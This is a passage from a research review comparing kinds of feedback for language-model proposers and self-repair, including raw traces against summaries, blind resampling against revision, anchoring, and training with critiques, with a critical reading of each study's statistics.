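In the prompt task, the system also reached a validation score of 0.80 after about 100 rollouts, compared with about 600 when it received only the score.

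These results support giving the proposer more information, but only partly support giving it written diagnostics. In the prompt task, the extra information was a set of scores for separate aspects of the answer. In the kernel task, it included compiler errors, failed tests and relevant passages from the programming manual. Some of the gain may have come from the manual, which a designer could supply without feedback on earlier kernels.

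More information also lowered the score in one of their experiments. When the system optimised kernels together, techniques discovered for one operation helped with others. But when it packed different numbers of circles at the same time, the best score for 26 circles fell from 2.6360 to 2.6313 with seven versions of the problem and to 2.5973 with eleven. The best arrangement changes unpredictably with the number of circles, so results from the other versions mostly distracted the system.

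### Raw traces against summaries

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence for detailed feedback. A harness is the program around a language model that decides what to store, what to retrieve and what to put in the prompt. Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, proposed new harnesses. It could search files containing the code, scores and traces of every earlier harness. A trace is the raw record of an attempt, including the prompts, the model's replies and any tools it used.

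The researchers varied what the proposer could read while it designed harnesses for classifying text. The tasks were to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the starting chemicals for a reaction from its product. Each search produced 40 harnesses. The table also includes blind resampling, in which the proposer started afresh from the original harnesses each time:

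| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses that beat using no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |
| Nothing about earlier attempts | 34.0% | 44.2% | – |

Adding summaries to the scores lowered the best result but not the median. Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries may do harm by removing useful details. In Blackwell's terms, scores plus summaries are at least as informative as scores alone, so an ideal proposer would do no worse with both, but a real one could do worse, for example by relying on a summary that attributes a failure to the wrong part of the harness.

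But the difference between 41.3% and 38.7% is too small to show this. Lee and colleagues report no repeated searches, and the counts in the last column fit a single search of 40 harnesses per condition. If the scores in the first row were independent and normally distributed, the 6.7-point gap between the median and the best of 40 would imply a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. The difference between the best scores of two identical searches would then have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a gap of 2.6 could easily be luck. Real searches probably vary more, because one good early idea can improve all the harnesses that follow.

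Chance could also explain why blind resampling found a better harness than either search with compressed feedback. Still, that result does not suggest that the proposer benefited from reading earlier scores and code, with or without summaries.

The advantage of raw traces is much harder to attribute to luck. The median harness from the search with raw traces beat the best harness from each search with compressed feedback. Lee and colleagues also ran GEPA and two other search methods on the task, whose best results were between 40.2% and 45.6%. Including the other three rows of the table, six searches lacked full access to the traces, and the search with full access beat the best of them by 11 points. That is still only one search, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

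These accuracies come from the examples that guided the search, so the highest is probably an overestimate. On separate test examples, the harness the researchers selected scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one.

The experiment also changed which model decided what was important. Another language model wrote each summary before the proposer had formed any theory about the failure. With the raw traces, the proposer could form a theory and then look for lines that would confirm or refute it. A proposer that could request new summaries as it worked might do better than one given fixed summaries.

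### How a proposer used the traces

Lee and colleagues also describe a search on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 long computer tasks. The proposer read a median of 82 files before each new attempt, about 40% of them traces. The starting harness solved 64.4% of the tasks.

The first two attempts each combined a plausible bug fix with new instructions telling the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer compared them and inferred that the shared instructions made the agent delete files it still needed. Its third attempt kept the bug fixes without the instructions and scored 63.3%.

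The scores and code alone would have shown that the instructions were common to both failures. The traces could also show what the agent did after reading the instructions, which makes the explanation more convincing and suggests which other changes to avoid.

Even so, the first six attempts all scored below the starting harness. The seventh, which was the first to score higher, left the existing steps unchanged and gave the agent a short description of the computer before it began, including the installed programming languages, so the agent didn't have to find this out for itself.

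The final harness solved 76.4% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the harness it was based on, a difference of one or two tasks out of 89. The researchers used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test. They checked the code for answers to particular tasks, but that check can't detect every kind of overfitting.

### A second set of almost identical figures

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) extended the method to search for harnesses that are accurate, safe and cheap to run. It also compared three kinds of feedback on a text-classification task. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with summaries added and 57.0% with full traces.

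There are good reasons not to count this as a replication of Lee and colleagues' result, although it looks like one. Two of the three figures are within 0.3 points of the earlier ones, even though the two teams used different examples and models. The third, 34.9%, matches the earlier median for summaries, not the earlier best of 38.7%. The paper doesn't explain the similarity or give the number of searches.

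The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The search used 50 examples and marked each answer right or wrong, so a single harness could score 34% or 36% but not 34.9%. On test examples for the same task, the harness found with full traces averaged 73.0% across 12 models, and one found without traces averaged 71.0%. This 2-point gap is far smaller than the 16-point gap in the feedback comparison.

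*MoMHa* found little benefit from traces in its main experiment. One proposer read the traces and separate results for each example, and another saw only one number that combined accuracy, safety and cost. Over ten tasks, the overall scores were 0.611 with traces and 0.604 without. Average accuracy on the seven tasks that tested ability was 0.539 in both cases. Average safety was 0.781 with traces and 0.754 without, but the score was higher with traces on only one of the three safety tasks.

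The differences on single tasks were much larger and went in both directions. Harnesses found using traces scored 6 points higher on a set of maths problems, while those found using only the single number scored 11 points higher on a fact-checking benchmark and 8 points higher on a programming task. Such swings would be likely if each search depended heavily on luck. The paper's error margins don't capture this, because they measure how much results vary between the models that use a finished harness, not between repeated searches.

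The proposer in this experiment may also have had less to learn from traces. Mukherjee and Tanjim gave it a guide to each task, with promising strategies and common mistakes from earlier searches. Even when the proposer received only a number, its prompt probably already contained much of the information in the traces.

### When feedback itself made little difference

In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) found an even smaller difference between diagnostics and a single number in protein design. They replayed 36 published experiments that had measured how well thousands of variants of a protein worked. A small model learned to predict the measurements from an initial 96, plus another 96 in each of six rounds. In each round, the language model Claude Opus 5 could change the small model's settings and the rule for choosing which variants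 to measure next.

With full feedback, the language model read a report on where the predictor made errors and how reliable its confidence was. With scalar feedback, the report contained only one number, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings on the measurements so far. The researchers judged the final predictors by

z = artanh(ρ)

where ρ is the rank correlation on variants that the language model never saw. The average z was about 0.59 under both kinds of feedback, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.53. The difference was 0.0006.

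Zeng and Luo point out that this doesn't prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. Their other comparisons suggest that the difference was so small because repeated feedback may add little in any form. Six rounds of full feedback did not detectably beat a single recommendation in the first round, and on ranking they did not detectably beat random changes to the settings.

Results on other measures were mixed. Scalar feedback did slightly better at finding the best variants (0.403 against 0.391 on a scale from 0 to 1), while full feedback ranked variants slightly better when the test covered parts of the protein missing from the training data (0.461 against 0.446).

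The first round also shows that a diagnosis may depend little on the diagnostics. In six explanations that the paper reprints, from several proteins, the language model concluded each time that the predictor was fitting noise and needed stronger regularisation, which keeps a model simple. Anyone who knew that the predictor had only 96 measurements and many input features could have guessed this without reading the diagnostics.

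Better settings could still raise z, by 0.072 on average in a separate check with 672 randomly chosen measurements. When a fixed rule chose the measurements at random, the language model achieved some of this gain by changing the settings, which raised z from 0.603 to 0.647. When the model also chose the measurements, z was only 0.590.

The rankings may have been worse because the language model's choices made the feedback less representative. If it measures mostly promising variants, feedback on them may be a poor guide to the whole protein. The correlation in the model's feedback differed from the test result by 0.152 on average (in units of z), compared with 0.032 when a random rule chose the measurements and the settings stayed fixed. Zeng and Luo caution that they haven't shown that this difference caused the worse rankings. They also didn't test scalar feedback with random measurements,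 although the language model's changes helped most when measurements were random.

### Feedback in an unfamiliar language

Complete, accurate feedback can still fail to help a proposer that lacks the skill to act on it. Redko and colleagues asked language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used programming language, and in TVM IR, a much rarer one. After each attempt, the system ran the kernel, and a second call to the language model gave advice on how to fix the kernel if it had failed or make it faster if it had worked.

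These are the shares of correct kernels on the first and fifth attempts, for the harder of two sets of problems with small inputs:

| Model | CUDA | TVM IR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33% → 44% | 65% → 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% → 17% | 69% → 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35% → 56% | 77% → 49% |

The first TVM kernels were correct more often than the first CUDA kernels because the model started from a slow but working TVM program, whereas for CUDA it had to translate a program from another language. This could explain part of the decline, since there were more working kernels to break. But with the benchmark's original input sizes, gpt-oss-120b's TVM kernels were initially correct less often than its CUDA kernels and still got worse.

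Redko and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when a model knows the language well and can hurt when it doesn't. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in more than the language, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation. The main experiment shows that repeated revision made TVM kernels worse, but because it had no version with scores alone, it doesn't show whether shorter feedback would have done less damage.

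The damage is partly avoidable. The table counts each model's latest kernel, but a search can keep every version and return the best one, so a bad revision wastes an attempt without losing a working program. When the best version so far is counted instead, later rounds still improved some of the TVM kernels.

Proposers can also ignore useful information. In another experiment, the researchers told models the size of the input that a CUDA kernel would process, and in some prompts they also told them to pay attention to it. The best settings depend on the input size, but the models used the same few settings for almost every size. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. Because of these usual choices, some kernels took up to 1.76 times as long as necessary.

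### Describing a fault and prescribing a repair

Diagnostics can describe what happened, recommend a change, or do both. Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, did both to repair reward functions. A language model wrote the code for a reward, a simulated robot trained on it, and the language model then read how each part of the reward had changed during training. Its instructions also suggested responses to common patterns, such as rescaling, rewriting or removing a part that had stayed almost constant.

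When the researchers replaced this report with only the robot's task score, average performance fell by 28.6%. A breakdown of the reward helps here because the score can't show which part of the code had no effect. The advice is also fairly safe, since it lets the proposer choose among several possible repairs and the next training run tests the result.

Drchal (2026), in *Object Aligner*, produces more specific instructions without using a language model to write them. The program compares a structured answer, such as a list of people and their managers, with the correct answer. It then lists the changes that would raise the score, with the largest gains first. The gains add up to exactly

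1 − score

so the full list accounts for every lost point. In Drchal's example, an answer scores 0.77. Three of the suggested repairs are worth 0.062 each, one is worth 0.042 and one is worth 0.003, which together make up the missing 0.23.

Unlike a summary written by a language model, a list like this can't omit a large error or invent one that didn't affect the score. Drchal used the program to give GEPA scores and, in some runs, written feedback. According to the paper, it helped or made no difference on every dataset.

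But an exact list of repairs may not be a good diagnosis. In the same example, the answer has two agenda items in the wrong order. The feedback lists this as two repairs: remove "reviews" from one place and add it in another. Both are correct, but a proposer has to combine them to see that the order was wrong. It must then work out a general instruction, such as "list agenda items in the order they will take place", because GEPA is improving the prompt rather than this one answer.

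Feedback derived from a score also inherits the score's mistakes. Many structured answers use arbitrary labels. For example, six people could be numbered 1 to 6 or 90 to 95. Drchal took 100 correct answers and changed only these labels. A simple comparison that required the labels to match gave the answers an average score of 0.738, while Object Aligner, which first works out which labels correspond, gave every answer a score of 1. If the proposer received a list of repairs based on the simple comparison, every item would tell it to fix an error that didn't exist.

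## Repairing a failed attempt versus starting again

When a program fails its tests, a language model can revise it or write a new one from the original prompt. Many reports of gains from feedback compare revision with stopping after the first attempt. This comparison can't show that the feedback helped, because a second attempt raises the score even if the model learns nothing from the first.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

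1 − (1 − p)^k

The fair comparison for a feedback system is blind resampling, in which the model gets the same number of attempts at the original prompt and never sees its failures. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it within five fresh attempts 83% of the time. A feedback system that reaches 75% in five attempts therefore does worse than resampling, even though 75% is far above the model's single-attempt rate.

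### Separating the feedback from the extra attempt

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, made this comparison with three small versions of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short programming tasks. Each model wrote one program per task, then got up to eight more attempts at the tasks it had failed. There were four kinds of retry:

- Blind resampling used only the original prompt.
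- A failure notice added the failed program and a statement that it was incorrect.
- Test output added the failed program, an input that broke it, the expected result and the actual result.
- Reflection added an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

The failure notice is placebo feedback because it contains no information about what went wrong. Comparing blind resampling with the notice therefore measures the effect of seeing one's own failed program, and comparing the notice with the test output measures the value of the diagnostic information.

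| Model size | First attempt | Blind resampling | Failure notice | Test output | Test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, test output seems to add 12.2 points over the first attempt, but blind resampling adds 18.3. The failure notice scored the same as the test output, so the harm seems to come from showing the model its failed program. For the 3-billion-parameter model, test output beat the notice by 2.6 points, which could be chance. For the largest model, no condition differed significantly from blind resampling. Reflection scored highest there, but it used 2.5 times as many tokens as resampling.

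### Anchoring

Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its earlier program tends to make small edits to it instead of trying another approach. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. The model can get stuck near a bad program, much as a robot rewarded for progress can get stuck at a wall.

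Longer prompts alone don't explain the harm, since adding two of the model's correct programs for other tasks made no significant difference to its first attempts. Reflection made consecutive attempts less alike, and it did at least as well as the other two conditions that showed the failed program.

Verma also found that anchoring hurt better models less. In runs that included a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, the failure notice lowered performance by 13.8 points for the weakest model, which solved 20% of tasks at first, and by 1.9 points for the strongest, which solved 71%. Verma suggests that a strong model's failed program is a better starting point for edits than a weak model's.

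Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that fails fewer tasks at first has fewer to lose on the retries. As a share of the tasks each model initially failed, the loss was about 17% for both the weakest model and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though the Qwen model solved three times as many tasks at first. Only the two largest models had clearly smaller losses, at 11% and 7%, so the evidence that anchoring declines with ability is weaker than the original figures suggest.

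The study has one author and covers small models, short functions and one set of tasks. Its test output included inputs from the tests used to score the programs, which should have favoured the conditions that lost.

### Other comparisons on short programs

As Verma notes, Theo Olausson and colleagues found in 2024 that self-repair was often no better than drawing additional independent samples. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Flash and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On programming problems, independent attempts consistently beat successive revisions, even when the revising model saw error messages.

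*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) is more favourable to repair. With five attempts per problem, repair matched or beat resampling for three of four models and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. But the models always chose the most likely next token when repairing and chose more randomly when resampling, so feedback wasn't the only difference. Some of the token saving may also have come from repair stopping at the first success, if resampling always drew all five samples.

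The information in test output can matter even for small models. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) showed models their failed programs, with or without facts about what happened when the programs ran. With the facts, the models repaired 21 programs that they didn't repair from the code alone, and failed to repair 3 that they did. They also repaired a net 15 more programs with the facts than with generic advice in the same format. In follow-up tests on harder cases, however, an execution trace helped no more than text without useful content.

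The form of the information matters too. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described the same failure to a model either as a wrong output for a particular input or as a broken general rule, such as "the output must be sorted". On a set of hard contest problems, success rose from 28.1% to 32.0% with the first description and to 36.2% with the second. Both conditions allowed one extra attempt, so the extra attempt can't explain the 4.2-point difference. It could explain the 3.9-point gain from the first description, because the experiment didn't test a retry without feedback.

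### Good advice without a diagnosis

Verma didn't test feedback that leaves out the failed program. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, did so with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. A simple set of rules sorted each failure into one of 14 types and looked up fixed advice for it, such as lifting the object after grasping it. The model then wrote a new program for the original scene. These are the results for 252 programs that had failed to lift or stack cubes:

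| What the retry prompt added | Solved within five retries |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.3% |
| Advice for this type of failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different type of failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| The same advice after every failure | 86.1% |
| The failed program to edit, with advice for this type of failure | 21.4% |

The advice helped, but matching it to the failure added no benefit. The advice probably worked as general instructions for the task, which a designer could have provided from the start. On 700 new scenes, putting the fixed advice in the first prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, the model had solved 92.4% of the scenes, compared with 89.6% when it received matched advice only after failures.

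The very low score for editing is consistent with anchoring, but the editing prompt also changed the instruction from writing a program to revising one, so the cause is uncertain. The advice was coarse, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a detailed trace would help.

Advice can do harm when it doesn't suit the task. In another task, the robot had to hold a nut by its rim, but the advice was to grasp objects at the centre. The success rate was 82.5% with the advice and 97.5% with blind resampling. With or without the advice, a 32-billion-parameter model solved the same 52 of the 55 stacking tasks it had initially failed.

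### Frontier models and longer tasks

A failed attempt at a long task may contain information that is expensive to rediscover, such as which software a computer has or which installation method fails. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the TerminalBench-2 tasks described earlier. In one condition, the agent made five independent attempts. In the other, each attempt after the first began with a summary of the previous one and whether it had passed the tests. These are the shares of tasks solved at least once, averaged over two runs:

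| Model | One attempt | Five independent attempts | Five attempts with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 87.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9% | 74.1% | 77.6% |

Here, summaries of earlier attempts helped all three models, but about three-quarters of the average improvement over one attempt also came from independent attempts. With ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.1% with summaries and 88.7% without.

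The paper also lists pass@1 scores that are higher for independent attempts, 82.0% to 76.9%. But 82.0% is also the share of tasks solved in at least one of the five independent attempts, so the two pass@1 scores don't seem to measure the same thing.

Unlike editing a failed program, the successful method started each attempt on a fresh virtual computer and gave the agent a summary of the failed work. This may have preserved useful discoveries while leaving the agent less anchored to the failed attempt. Searching for a better harness, as in the previous section, solved 79.0% of tasks, fewer than either kind of retry.

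The advantage disappeared when the agent didn't receive test results. Success averaged 68.2% with one attempt, 69.3% with successive attempts and 72.3% with independent ones. The comparison between the last two slightly favours independent attempts, because the agent chose the best of those but had to submit the last of its successive ones, even if an earlier one was right.

Agents may also fail to notice that they need to repair anything. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 200 software bugs to fix. Letting the agents run the project's code raised success by only 1.25 percentage points, which could be chance. In 81% to 100% of failures, the agent's final program had passed the tests the agent chose to run but failed the official ones. The feedback was accurate but partial, so the agent had no reason to try again. The experiment only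 compared agents that could run the code with agents that couldn't, so it doesn't show whether using the computing time for fresh attempts would have worked better.

### When accurate feedback isn't enough

Better feedback doesn't guarantee a successful repair. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer, and sometimes a full solution, and explained each mistake without revealing the answer. Before trying again, the models saw this explanation and all their earlier attempts.

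Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the level they could have reached by using all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues call this resistance "feedback friction". On four benchmarks, another language model attributed 63% to 100% of two Claude models' remaining errors to a failure to use clear, accurate feedback. The models' confidence in their first answers didn't predict which errors would persist.

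Detailed explanations still helped much more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. On AIME, they raised the final accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick by 26.7 points to 73.3%, or eight more problems out of 30. Unlike the test output in Verma's experiment, these explanations came from a model that knew the answer. Such feedback is rarely available when nobody has solved the problem yet.

Forcing variety also raised accuracy, but not to the target. In each round, two models generated 25 answers, discarded any that repeated an earlier wrong answer and chose at random from the rest. On multiple-choice questions, some of the gain may come simply from ruling out wrong options.

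In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models using accurate, complete feedback. The models had to write text under exact rules, such as using a set number of words and including certain phrases. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

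The weaker models wrote poor first drafts and were also worse at revising. When two models revised the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% to 85% of the time, while three other models of similar or larger size succeeded 8% to 34% of the time. The models also responded differently to the same feedback. One typically left the word count unchanged whether it was asked to cut 10 words or add 20.

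Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly. To test whether the conversation history caused this, the researchers deleted the earlier conversation and kept only the current draft and feedback. On the word-count task, this raised the chance that the next draft would be new by 42 percentage points for one model and 49 for another, but it raised final success by only 11 and 5 points. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common.

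These results suggest that anchoring may not be the whole explanation. Deleting the history can stop a model from repeating itself, but the model must still be able to write a draft that meets the rules. The deletion also left the latest failed draft in place, so it was a weaker intervention than blind resampling.

### Training models to use critiques

All these experiments kept the models' parameters fixed. Training can teach a model to use critiques better, or to give better first answers without them.

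*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* aims to improve a model's first answers. A much larger model critiqued the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One method trains the Llama model to produce its improved second answer without seeing the critique.

This method, self-distillation, needs a suitable baseline. If critiques make all the second answers correct, subtracting their mean reward gives every answer an advantage of zero, even if the model still fails without a critique. The researchers therefore subtract the mean reward of the first answers:

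A_i = R(second answer i) − mean R(first answers)

If one of four first answers is correct, each correct second answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The update shrinks only as the model succeeds more often on its first attempt.

The other method uses the critiques as an auxiliary loss by training the model to predict them. These are the shares of correct first answers after training, with no critique available:

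| Task | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critiques | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest paths | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrices | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

GRPO with two attempts also had access to critiques, so comparing self-distillation with it shows the value of training the critiques' effects into first answers. The gain was very large on two puzzles but small on the third and on mathematics. Replacing the critiques with a sentence that stated only whether the answer was correct made self-distillation do worse on both tasks tested, the logic puzzles and mathematics.

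*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes Critique-GRPO, which uses critiques only when every answer in a group is wrong. The model revises its answers using the critiques, and the method adds some of the revisions to the group, prioritising correct ones. A group that would have produced no update can then contain a correct answer. The method also gives extra weight to parts of the revisions to which the model assigned low probability.

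These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant without two of GRPO's normalisations | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, told only that the answer is wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

More than 40% of the gain over Dr. GRPO came without any explanation of the error. Small contests also have a large effect on the averages. For Qwen2.5-7B, two contests with 70 problems in total accounted for about four-fifths of the full method's 4.4-point gain over Dr. GRPO.

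Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Training on one random revision per group raised the average by 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely steps added 3.1. The weighting requires the revisions, so its gain depends partly on the critiques. The differences between these gains are also uncertain because most of the 3.1 points came from the same two contests.

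Step-by-step critiques helped the model correct its answers to training questions it had failed in all four attempts. They led to at least one correct revision for 55% of these questions, compared with 7% when the model was told only that its answer was wrong. But the main comparisons don't include the training equivalent of blind resampling, which would use the extra attempts to generate fresh answers and add any correct ones to the group.
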